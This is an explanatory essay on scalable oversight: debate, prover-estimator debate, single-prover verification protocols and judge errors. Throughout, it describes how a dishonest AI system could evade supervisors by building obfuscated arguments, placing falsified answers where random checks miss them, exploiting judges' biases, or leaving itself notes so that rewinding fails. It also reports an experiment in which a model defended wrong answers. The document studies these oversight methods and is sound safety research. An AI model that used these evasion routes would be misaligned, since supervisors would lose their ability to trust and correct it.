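In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often construct arguments with a fatal flaw that was very hard to find. In these obfuscated arguments, both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know there is a flaw, but neither knows where it is.

Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can choose a number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell could find a factor by halving the range about 1,000 times, and no known method can factor such a number in a feasible time.

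The honest debater can present the proof that the quick test works, but the dishonest one can reply that this proof must also contain a mistake, which it can't locate either. The judge then has two arguments to compare, with the same objection to each. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so a few random checks will rarely tell them apart.

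Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because a claim about factors looks so different from a proof that a test works. They were more worried about their physics questions because, as far as they could tell, someone could construct a dishonest answer to every question with an argument that nobody could distinguish from an honest one.

Their recipe starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it. If the answer is wrong, the flaw is about as likely to be in the subclaim as in the step from the subclaim to the answer. If the debater can split both parts in the same way, the flaw could be in any of about 1,000 places after ten rounds.

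The caffeine review could run into the same problem. Suppose a pattern in the final digits of 10,000 exam marks shows that someone invented a few of them, but not which ones. The writer claims that every mark is genuine and offers to defend any of them. The critic will almost certainly pick a genuine mark and lose.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that random checks would find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument.

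One possible response is to test whether the writer can do what it claims. In the example with prime factors, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the critic could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the writer where the factors of the product lie. Because the critic chose the primes, it can check the answer. This works only if the writer can't distinguish the test from the real question, and the post gives examples of problems for which producing test cases with known answers is infeasible.

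### Estimating instead of pointing

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) drops the requirement that the critic find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and a second, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The two systems repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

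Suppose a dishonest prover's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. In ordinary debate, the critic would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the false one. Here the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says the estimate for a subclaim is too low and a person judges that subclaim, the prover's reward is 1 if the subclaim is true or 0 if it is false, minus the estimate of 0.9. The prover therefore gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average reward is zero. Its average reward is also zero if it says the estimate is too high.

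Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it. If the estimator still estimates 90%, the prover can call the estimate too low and gain 0.1 every time. The rewards therefore distinguish a prover that knows its subclaims are true from one that is relying on the flaw not coming up.

The estimator also has to be consistent from one round to the next. If it assigns a claim a low probability, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply a high one, the prover can earn a reward by indicating whether the estimate was too high or too low. Rewards grow with each round, so an honest prover that eventually finds an inconsistency gains more than it could have lost earlier.

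#### Arguments that survive small errors

An estimator can be consistent and still reject a true claim. In the example above, the claim needs all ten subclaims, and all ten are true. The estimator can assign each a probability of 0.9, as if one were false without identifying which, and so reject the claim. Each estimate is wrong by only 0.1, so an honest prover gains little by objecting to any one of them. With more subclaims, each error would be smaller and the prover would gain even less.

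The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to stable arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of getting the wrong answer,

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*,

regardless of how the errors are related to one another.

Suppose eight of twelve caffeine studies show a benefit, and the claim is that most do. The claim is false only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so its *ρ* is 4. The 4% limit holds even if several studies share a flaw, as long as each study's chance of being wrong is still 1%. An argument that needs all twelve studies to be right could have a 12% chance of failing, so its *ρ* is 12.

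This definition corrects one in an earlier preprint, which defined stability using conditional probabilities. The preprint's main theorem contained an error, which three co-authors found and fixed. The corrected paper, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, appeared in July 2026.

In the corrected theorem, if an honest prover has a stable argument over *d* levels and knows the answers to its own subclaims, it earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) on average. Training then needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to get a useful signal. It would need on the order of *q*^*d* if a critic had to pick one of *q* subclaims at random on each level. With twelve subclaims per level, three levels and *ρ* = 4, that is roughly 64 debates compared with 1,728.

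Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If a prover uses an unstable or obfuscated argument for a false claim, the estimator can still keep its average reward close to zero. But the procedure also rejects true claims when the prover has only unstable arguments for them.

#### What the estimator needs

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound on how much more contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. For twelve subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion. The theory treats *q* as a small constant, so a prover would have to split a large body of evidence over several levels.

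The proof shows that good estimates exist, but it constructs them from the true answers, which nobody has when the estimates are needed. Training would have to find the estimates another way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any one question can be wrong.

In the comments on the 2025 summary, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the method assumes the two systems are similar and that the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or the same context. If the prover is much stronger or very different, it could make arguments that the estimator can't handle.

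### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes praised the technical work in the same comments, but argued that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She had always considered them a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same without being fooled, and she didn't think the new procedure solved the examples from 2020. She also objected that the stability requirement excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

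Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said that experiments on scalable oversight since the original paper had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped for more trials with people and for datasets designed to expose it. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, thought the result might matter more than Barnes had suggested. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that they threaten only completeness, and that those people should change their minds significantly.

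Barnes was commenting on the first definition of stability. The corrected definition allows errors to accumulate, but this does little to answer her. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has *ρ* = 10, so the theorem covers it. But *ρ* then equals the number of subclaims, so the procedure needs about as many debates as picking subclaims at random would.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions fall into two groups. Lean could check mathematical claims, where every step matters, and prover-estimator debate could handle claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Nobody knows how often claims like these have stable arguments. Pfau proposed studying this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. He added that it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for such questions.

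## Checking a single system's claim with a few questions

Debate protects a judge only if one of the two systems argues for the truth and is capable enough to rebut the other. A supervisor may not have such a system, because two models with similar training could share a blind spot or both gain by hiding the same problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore studies what a supervisor can do with a single untrusted system and a few human answers.

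Such problems have a long history in proof theory. A powerful party, the prover, makes a claim, and a weaker party, the verifier, checks it. In the caffeine review, the AI system is the prover. Suppose it claims that most of the 400 studies have no clear methodological flaw, and the supervisor can have a person read only 20 of them.

### Why the classical method fails with people

Adi Shamir's 1992 paper "IP = PSPACE" suggests that one prover should be enough. It shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate covers, and that the verifier will almost always catch a prover that lies.

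The method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas give the right answers for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. At *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, for instance, "*x* or *y*" equals −7. Such values have no logical meaning, but they make errors much easier to catch.

Suppose the 400 verdicts are a list of zeros and ones, and each study's number is written with nine binary digits, so that study 37 is 000100101. A standard method turns the list into a polynomial in nine variables that gives the right verdict for every study. If the prover changes one verdict, the new polynomial differs from the old one almost everywhere. If all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near a million, checking a single random point would reveal the change more than 99.99%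 of the time, while reading one random study would reveal it one time in 400.

But the verifier has to know the correct value at that random point. If the verdicts came from a known formula, the verifier could plug in the random numbers. Here the verdicts come from a person, who would have to say whether there is a flaw in a study whose first binary digit is 58,203, and no such study exists. Making up an answer wouldn't help, because it would have to fit the same polynomial as the real answers.

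A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when the prover and the verifier can both consult an oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, but the matching theorem for debate does, because two debaters can narrow their disagreement down to one ordinary question that a person can answer. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise "in order to be relevant to AI safety".

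This is a rule of thumb, and a result that satisfies it can still be of little use. The oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI systems, so a theorem about debate can relativise without addressing the problem of obfuscated arguments. The rule also matters less where a program can do the checking, as Lean does for mathematical proofs. A result that doesn't relativise may also turn out to be useful.

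### When every answer matters

No single-prover method can reduce the number of human answers needed on every task. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for an oracle whose answers are random. For some tasks of *t* steps, the number of queries the verifier needs grows as fast as *t*. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, or if we assume that a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

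The reason is easiest to see with a claim that depends on every answer, such as the claim that none of the 400 studies has a flaw. Suppose this is true in one world, and a second world is identical except that study 212 has a flaw. In the second world, a dishonest prover can pretend that study 212 has no flaw and send the same messages an honest prover would send in the first. The verifier can then tell the two worlds apart only by asking a person about study 212. Ten random queries have a 2.5% chance of including that study, and a 50% chance requires 200 queries.

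In a debate, a truthful opponent would point to study 212. Without such an opponent, the supervisor needs either a task whose result doesn't depend on any single answer, or an oracle with more structure than a random one. Chen and colleagues give a method for each case.

### Results that survive some changed answers

A robust computation is a procedure whose result stays the same if someone changes a small fraction of the human answers it uses. It is *ε*-robust if the result survives any changes to at most a fraction *ε* of the answers. If a changed answer leads the procedure to ask different questions later, only the original change counts toward that fraction.

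Suppose judges would find no clear flaw in 261 of the 400 studies. The claim that most studies are sound stays true if any 60 of these judgments change, since at least 201 studies would still be judged sound. Its *ε* is therefore 60/400, or 15%.

In the simplest version of Chen and colleagues' protocol, a program acts as the verifier and consults a person only at the end:

1. The AI system carries out the whole task and records every question and answer.
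2. It sends the program a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. Any later change to the record would no longer match the fingerprint.
3. It proves to the program that the record matches the fingerprint, and that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. This step takes the answers as given, so it needs no human judgement and standard cryptographic proofs can handle it.
4. The program picks 2/*ε* entries at random and has a person answer the same questions. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

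Suppose the system falsely claims that most of the studies are flawed. To support that claim, its record must contain at least 61 false verdicts, so each random check has at least a 15% chance of finding one. By the earlier formula for random checks, 14 checks miss them all at most 10% of the time, and 29 checks less than 1% of the time.

The fingerprint stops the system from waiting to see which studies the program picks and then giving honest verdicts on those. It works only if the system can't find two records with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give a version that doesn't rely on cryptography, but it needs more human answers when later questions depend on earlier ones.

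The number of checks depends on *ε* and not on the length of the task, so a review of four million studies with the same 15% margin would also need only 14. A narrower margin requires more checks. If the result for 400 studies can tolerate at most four changes, *ε* is 1% and the protocol needs 200 checks. If it can tolerate only two, the protocol needs 400, and the supervisor might as well have someone read all 400 studies.

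The supervisor also has to know the margin, which depends on answers that nobody has checked. For a simple count, the supervisor can work it out from the record. If the record lists 261 sound studies and at most 60 of its entries are wrong, then at least 201 studies are sound by the judges' standard. A supervisor could therefore insist on a record with a wide margin.

### Rewinding the system

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) avoid cryptography by using the supervisor's control over the AI system. Once the system has worked out its record, the supervisor saves its state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about the next. As in cross-examination, the system can't adjust one answer to fit the other questions. The guarantee fails if the system can leave itself notes somewhere the rewinding doesn't erase.

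This version still needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/*ε*. It also relaxes the definition of robustness. Chen and colleagues require a procedure to be robust on every possible input, which rules out a simple majority count if some collection of studies would split 201 to 199. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the given input.

They tested the protocol on 50 images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier in place of a human judge. The classifier took six pixels of an image at a time and predicted whether they came from a particular digit. The full computation ran it on many random sets of pixels and took the majority answer. As the number of sets grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier still needed only about 76 of the classifier's answers, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result.

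Such a small number of checks can give that much confidence only if the votes were lopsided. The formula for random checks implies that roughly 30% of the answers could have changed without changing the results. The savings in computing time were smaller than the savings in queries. The verifier became faster than running the whole computation only at about seven million sets of pixels, and at the largest sizes the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly.

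### Oracles that follow a simple formula

Chen and colleagues' other method works even when the result depends on every answer. It assumes instead that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Such an oracle has a value at every point, so the classical arithmetic works again.

The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks for the value of each polynomial there, and checks with the oracle that the answer fits the question. If any recorded answer is wrong, the two polynomials will disagree with the oracle at almost every point, so one query is enough.

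But that query is at a random algebraic point, as in the classical method, so a person couldn't answer it. The method suits databases better, because there is a standard way to extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. Even then, someone the supervisor trusts has to supply the polynomial's value at the random point, and for an arbitrary database that value can depend on every entry.

Chen and colleagues see this case as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A supervisor might fit such a model to a person's past answers and use it as the oracle. The protocol would then show only that the AI system's claim agrees with the model, which could be wrong about the person.

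### Whether redundancy makes a task robust

Most of the practical value of these protocols depends on how many tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume that tasks involving human judgement are robust, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many other tasks could become robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

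The paper's opening example shows how hard it can be to check a claim with a few questions. An AI system writes a long legal contract, and a supervisor wants to verify that every passage is correct. One bad clause makes that claim false, so the result isn't robust.

Suppose the contract has 400 passages and 101 lawyers vote on each one, which makes 40,400 answers. A dishonest system can hide a clause that every lawyer would reject by falsifying only 51 answers, so the result can withstand at most 50 changes, or about 0.12% of the total. The protocol needs 1,616 checks, while asking one lawyer about each passage would take 400 questions.

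A larger panel doesn't make the check more robust. Doubling the number of lawyers doubles the number of answers the system has to falsify, but it also doubles the total, so the fraction stays at about one in 800. Repetition works well against slips that fall at random across the contract, but robustness has to hold wherever the changes fall, because a dishonest system can put them all in the same place.

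The supervisor could ask an easier question, such as whether at least 95% of the passages are acceptable. That result might well be robust, but a contract with one ruinous clause would pass.

In the caffeine review, a claim about what most studies show may have a comfortable margin, but a pooled average may not, because it gives more weight to larger trials. If one trial has 60% of all the students, the answer about whether to include it could decide the result, and random checks are no more likely to land on it than on any other study. Redundancy also doesn't help with mistakes that judges share, because the person who does the random check will make the same mistake as the panel.

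Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and whether anyone can turn the idea of redundancy into a precise theory. They also assume that the supervisor has a full description of the steps and lacks only the resources to carry them out. Many tasks people want to give AI systems have no such description.

### When the person doing the check makes a mistake

These protocols treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of ways to check a matrix multiplication appeared earlier, instead make the person the verifier and allow for mistakes in the person's checks. The person questions an AI system about a fixed claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass.

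Suppose that when a person performs a check correctly, a false claim passes at most half the time. The chance that a false claim passes five such checks is then at most (1/2)^5, or about 3%.

If the person performs a check correctly with probability *c*, and a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, the check as actually performed passes a false claim with probability at most

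1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This bound assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always lets a false claim through. With *q* = 50% and *c* = 95%, the bound is 52.5%, and the risk after five checks is only 4%, compared with 3% if no check is botched.

The effect on true claims is much larger. If any mistake in the five checks causes a true claim to be rejected, a judge who performs each check correctly 95% of the time will accept only 0.95^5, or 77%, of true claims. To accept 90% of them, the judge must perform each check correctly about 98% of the time. A true claim can also be rejected because the AI system answers a question inadequately. If the system answers adequately 99% of the time, a judge who is right 98% of the time on each check may accept only 86% of true claims.

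More checks make false claims less likely to pass but give true ones more chances to fail. For a judge who performs each check correctly 98% of the time, with adequate answers from the system, the limits are:

| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 3 | 13% | 94% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 89% |
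| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

If the supervisor wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, only a review of exactly five checks guarantees both. If the judge is instead right 95% of the time on each check, no number of checks guarantees both.

Zhang and colleagues prove that these limits don't require the checks to be independent, and that the limit on false claims holds whatever strategy the AI system uses. However, the probabilities for each check must hold regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. This requirement is a problem if the person wants to follow up on something suspicious, because nobody knows how likely an improvised question is to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues solve this by mixing improvised questions with random ones and counting only the guaranteed value of the random ones.

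That guaranteed value can be very small. One of their examples is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of covering it. An organiser who performs each check correctly 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. If only one question in five is random, the number rises to 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less work, but the organiser could still misread one.

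### When several small checks beat one large one

A supervisor could also ask a person to do one complete check that, done correctly, exposes every false claim. To accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, the person has to do that check correctly at least 95% of the time. To meet the same targets with five smaller checks that each let a false claim through half the time, the person has to do each one correctly about 98% of the time. So splitting the work helps only if it makes each check considerably easier.

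Zhang and colleagues model this by assuming that people are more reliable when they put in more effort or have more expertise, and less reliable when they have more to keep in mind. Dividing the same total effort among five checks leaves less for each, which can only lower reliability. Any benefit must therefore come from having less to keep in mind during each check.

The functions and values in this model are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in people. A good average success rate wouldn't justify the guarantee, because the person has to be reliable even when the AI system gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. The method also only works for claims that are definitely true or false.

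### Simulations with models in both roles

Zhang and colleagues' experiments used AI models in place of people. Most of the data came from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which introduced a procedure called prover-verifier deliberation. One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, usually weaker, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim that looks least secure. The first model can then add support or change its answer.

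The researchers looked at whether answers that the second model accepted unchanged were more likely to be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its answers. Of the answers Haiku accepted unchanged, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. Haiku accepted 101 of Sonnet's 151 right initial answers unchanged, and seven of its 47 wrong ones.

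The same pair did badly on 513 harder, expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions, with 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones accepted unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

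They also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on each of the science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they added that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A system trained against Haiku might produce more persuasive arguments than Sonnet did under either set of instructions.

No people took part in these simulations, so they can't show how reliably a person would perform the checks. They don't test the theorems either, because the second model chose both its challenges and when to accept. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which people get the same total time to review the same claims. Some would do one large check, others would do small checks with all the evidence in front of them, and the rest would do small checks and request evidence as they went.

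## Allowing for human errors whose location is unknown

Most of the guarantees for debate, and for checking a single system, treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their paper on doubly-efficient debate by asking what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions. Their theorem for random answers doesn't cover such errors. If 90% of raters overlook a flaw in a study, the theorem treats 10% as the correct probability of seeing the flaw.

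They suggested two versions of the problem. In one, the judge gets a random set of questions wrong. In the other, the judge can be wrong about any set of questions up to a certain size. The second version is harder, because the errors may fall on the questions a conclusion depends on. Suppose judges are wrong about four of the 400 caffeine studies, and the result depends on one large trial among the 400. If the four are random, judges have a 99% chance of being right about that trial. If the four could be any studies, the trial may be one of them, and a dishonest system would have good reason to build its case on it.

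Charlie Steiner raised a case like this in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of prover-estimator debate. Suppose people always find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. A prover could then ask about both "caffeine raised the students' marks" and "students did just as well without caffeine". The judge might give each an 80% chance, although they can't both be true. The estimator must then either predict the judge's answers and contradict itself, or stay consistent and disagree with the judge, so the prover can win either way.

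Geoffrey Irving replied that such a bias can spoil the result even if people answer every question in the full procedure that debate shortens. But he thought some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, and pointed to one he had already proposed.

### A limit on how much judges get wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts with a procedure that would give safe answers if judges made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. A supervisor could require the procedure itself to avoid every question that people get wrong, but Irving thinks this is a lot to ask. He instead assumes that judges are wrong about at most a fraction *ε* of questions:

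P(judges are wrong about *x*) ≤ *ε*,

where *x* is a question drawn at random from some distribution *μ*. The supervisor doesn't need to know which questions these are. If people are known to make a particular mistake, such as overlooking dropout figures in a table at the back, Irving hopes that other methods can deal with it.

The protocol is a debate in which an advocate argues that a claim is true and a sceptic argues that it is false. Irving adds a rule that lets the sceptic choose a set of questions and replace the judge's answer to any of them, provided that a question drawn from *μ* has probability at most *ε* of being in the set.

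This rule protects the supervisor from false claims. If a claim is false, the sceptic can choose exactly the questions that judges get wrong and correct their answers, because the assumption guarantees that this set is small enough. The procedure then runs on correct answers, so the advocate loses.

However, the sceptic can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. The supervisor can't prevent this, because they see only that the sceptic has overruled the judge, not whether the judge was right. A true claim therefore wins only if its argument survives every set of changes that the rule allows. Irving shows that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, the advocate can win if and only if it has such an argument.

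### One answer or twenty-one

If a field has 1,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, the sceptic can change the answers to ten of them.

If the advocate claims that study 37 has no clear flaw and supports this only with a judge's answer to that question, the sceptic rewrites the answer and wins, even if the judge was right. Asking 21 people doesn't help, because the sceptic changes the answer to the question, however many people were asked.

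Suppose the advocate claims that most of 21 studies show a benefit from caffeine, and judges would agree that all 21 do. The sceptic has to reverse 11 answers to overturn the majority but can reverse only 10, so the advocate wins. With 19 studies, reversing 10 answers would be enough, and the advocate would lose.

A true claim needs a wider margin if the judges have already made mistakes. They may be wrong about ten questions, and the sceptic can then change the answers to ten others. If all the studies really show a benefit, the advocate needs 41 of them to be certain of a majority.

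These figures hold even if the judges' mistakes are related, because the sceptic can choose any ten questions, including ten with the same trap. But the argument can't depend too heavily on any single answer. If all 21 studies count only when exam marks are a fair measure of learning, the sceptic needs to change only the answer about exam marks.

In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one weak point of this kind. For example, an AI system may have to spell out what a question means before presenting several pieces of evidence, and a mistake there could invalidate everything that follows. UK AISI suspects that accidental mistakes at such points do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks whether someone can formalize this as a theorem with weaker requirements for the argument.

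### Ordinary questions and the questions a trained system asks

The protocol is incomplete unless it specifies which questions count towards *ε*. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions debaters ask people once they have learned to play well.

Judges can be wrong much more often in debates than on ordinary questions. If they are wrong about 1% of a million ordinary questions, they get 10,000 wrong, and trained debaters may ask only those. The judges would then be wrong in every debate.

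Suppose the supervisor counts ordinary questions, both when estimating the judges' error rate and when limiting the sceptic. The sceptic can then rewrite 10,000 answers, which is enough to correct every mistake. But the whole caffeine review uses only about 1,600 answers, and the sceptic could reverse all of them. Even a majority vote in which every answer agreed would need at least 20,001 questions to survive. The system could therefore hardly ever establish a true claim, although the supervisor would be safe from false ones.

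Counting only the questions that debaters ask makes the limit much tighter. If debaters are equally likely to ask each of the review's 1,600 questions, the sceptic can change only 16 answers. This is closer to Chen and colleagues' definition of robust computation, which also counts changes among the answers that a procedure uses. But judges may be wrong about far more than 1% of these questions, since training rewards an advocate for finding questions on which judges make mistakes in the advocate's favour.

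It is dangerous to measure the judges' error rate on ordinary questions and then apply it to the questions in a debate. In the example, the judges would be wrong on every question the debaters asked, but the sceptic could correct only 1% of their answers.

The less the two distributions differ, the less the error rate can rise. If training makes no question more than five times as common as it ordinarily is, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 5%. In the example, training makes 10,000 questions 100 times as common, so the error rate can rise to 100%.

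A supervisor can learn which questions debaters ask by watching them, but may not know the ordinary distribution of questions. For example, it is unclear what the ordinary questions would be for judging a new kind of safety research. Irving stresses that the limit on errors is still an assumption, whichever distribution the supervisor uses.

### A frozen copy of the sceptic

Even if the supervisor knows the distribution, the sceptic has to commit to a set of questions that may be far too large to write down. If each question is 100 binary digits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions. Without a commitment, the sceptic could wait to see which answers the advocate relied on and then claim that those questions had been in the set all along.

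Irving suggests using the idea behind cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater can't see each other's answers:

1. Both debaters receive the question they are to argue about.
2. The supervisor saves the sceptic's state. Irving calls this frozen copy Cliff. Anyone can ask it whether it would reject the judge's answer to a particular question, and the supervisor restores the saved state after each reply.
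3. The supervisor draws random questions from *μ* and checks that the frozen copy doesn't reject too many.
4. The debate goes ahead. Whenever it reaches a question that the frozen copy rejects, the sceptic can choose the answer.

The check in the third step takes no human judgement, so it can use many questions. A copy that rejects 1% of questions would reject about 1,000 out of 100,000, so if a copy rejected 1,200, the supervisor could be almost certain that it was exceeding the limit. Because the supervisor makes the copy before the debate begins, both debaters can work out what it will reject, and the advocate can look for an argument that avoids those questions.

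The proposal is incomplete because the frozen copy has to plan for the whole debate in advance. If someone asks it about study 212, it has to decide whether that study belongs in the most useful 1% of questions to reject, given every argument the advocate might make. It can't remember what it said about other studies, so it also needs a plan that keeps its total rejections within the limit. This could be extremely hard even if each step of the debate is easy.

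Irving considered building up the copy's decisions gradually as the debate moves from a claim to its subclaims. The sceptic could divide its allowance among the branches, perhaps using half for whether the studies are sound and half for whether their results agree. But both branches might ask about study 37. If the sceptic rejects the judge's answer in one branch, it has to reject the same answer in the other, and it isn't clear which branch's allowance this should count against. Irving said he did not know how to solve this.

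Real systems also have limited computing power, so they can only account for sets they can describe efficiently. The set "studies whose dropout figures appear only in a table" is easy to describe, but people's mistakes may follow a pattern that the sceptic can't find. This would do less damage if the advocate couldn't find the pattern either. Irving's intuition was that something meaningful would still hold for limited debaters, but he wasn't confident.

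### Choosing the error rate

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose *ε*. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but many of the questions people will have to answer have no ground truth to compare their answers with.

Irving replied that supervisors can sometimes get more accurate answers by putting more resources into them, for instance by giving a more expert team more time. If supervisors know the distribution of questions, they can use these answers to learn something about *ε*. As with the statistician's random checks of the caffeine studies, a long run of agreement between the team and the usual judges would show that the judges rarely make mistakes the team can catch, but it would provide no evidence about mistakes that both make.

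*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and it runs into the same difficulty. It expects random errors to cancel out during training, so it focuses on systematic error. A developer could measure people's error rate in mathematics by comparing their judgements with the truth, but the rate may be different in subjects where nobody can check the answers. The sketch also lists as an unsolved problem what level of error would be "low enough".

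Irving's other suggestion was to set *ε* as high as possible while keeping the system useful. For example, a developer who wants help with safety research would raise *ε* until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this isn't a great option, but expected that developers would have to choose many safety settings this way.

A larger *ε* gives the sceptic more power, so this method finds roughly the most cautious setting at which the system is still useful. It doesn't show that the setting is cautious enough. If the system is useful only when *ε* is at most 2%, and judges are wrong about 5% of questions, the sceptic can correct less than half of their mistakes.

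Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, objected that people's errors have far more structure than a single error rate can describe. People make more mistakes when tired, rushed or stressed, and some judges are better than others at a given task. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, but manipulation can push many people in the same direction. A supervisor who uses a single rate therefore has to set it for the worst conditions the judges will face. Dearnaley would rather have AI systems study how people go wrong and correct for it, though he accepted that those systems would already have to be aligned enough to want to do this properly.

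### When the sceptic can reject everything relevant

Dai also asked what kinds of claims could survive the sceptic's changes, and gave an analogy suggesting there may be few. In the analogy, a machine that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop replaces the human judge. No ordinary program can work this out in every case. Two systems debate whether one particular program stops, and the limit *ε* counts all programs equally.

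Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to the one in dispute. The sceptic can therefore change every relevant answer and stay within the limit. The advocate can win only by proving the result without the machine, even though the machine never makes a mistake.

Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and noted that it assumes the sceptic sees the question before choosing its set. In the frozen-copy proposal, the sceptic does choose its set after seeing the question. Irving's reply discussed how to choose *ε* but didn't address the analogy.

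The caffeine review has the same problem when the sceptic can change 10,000 answers and the review uses only 1,600. A supervisor could reduce the sceptic's allowance by counting only a narrower class of questions, such as those about randomised trials of caffeine. But the narrower the class, the harder it is to justify the assumed error rate. People may be wrong about 1% of questions in general but 20% of those about dropout in caffeine trials.

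### Questions people have never considered

In a related exchange with Irving, Dai worried about debates that lead judges far from anything they have thought about before. A person facing a completely new kind of question may give a confused answer or need a long time to think it through. Dai regards philosophy as people's general but slow way of handling unfamiliar problems. A debater might also find a strange input that manipulates the judge.

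Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those on which people are usually right. If all the important questions differ too much, such a protocol would not answer them, and developers would have to find something more useful.

He also suggested that people could check a formal definition while they are still in familiar situations, and programs could then use it in place of some later human answers. Dai replied that people cannot quickly become confident in a formal answer to a philosophical problem. Several such answers have looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. His examples were decision theory, which studies how a rational agent should choose, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence.

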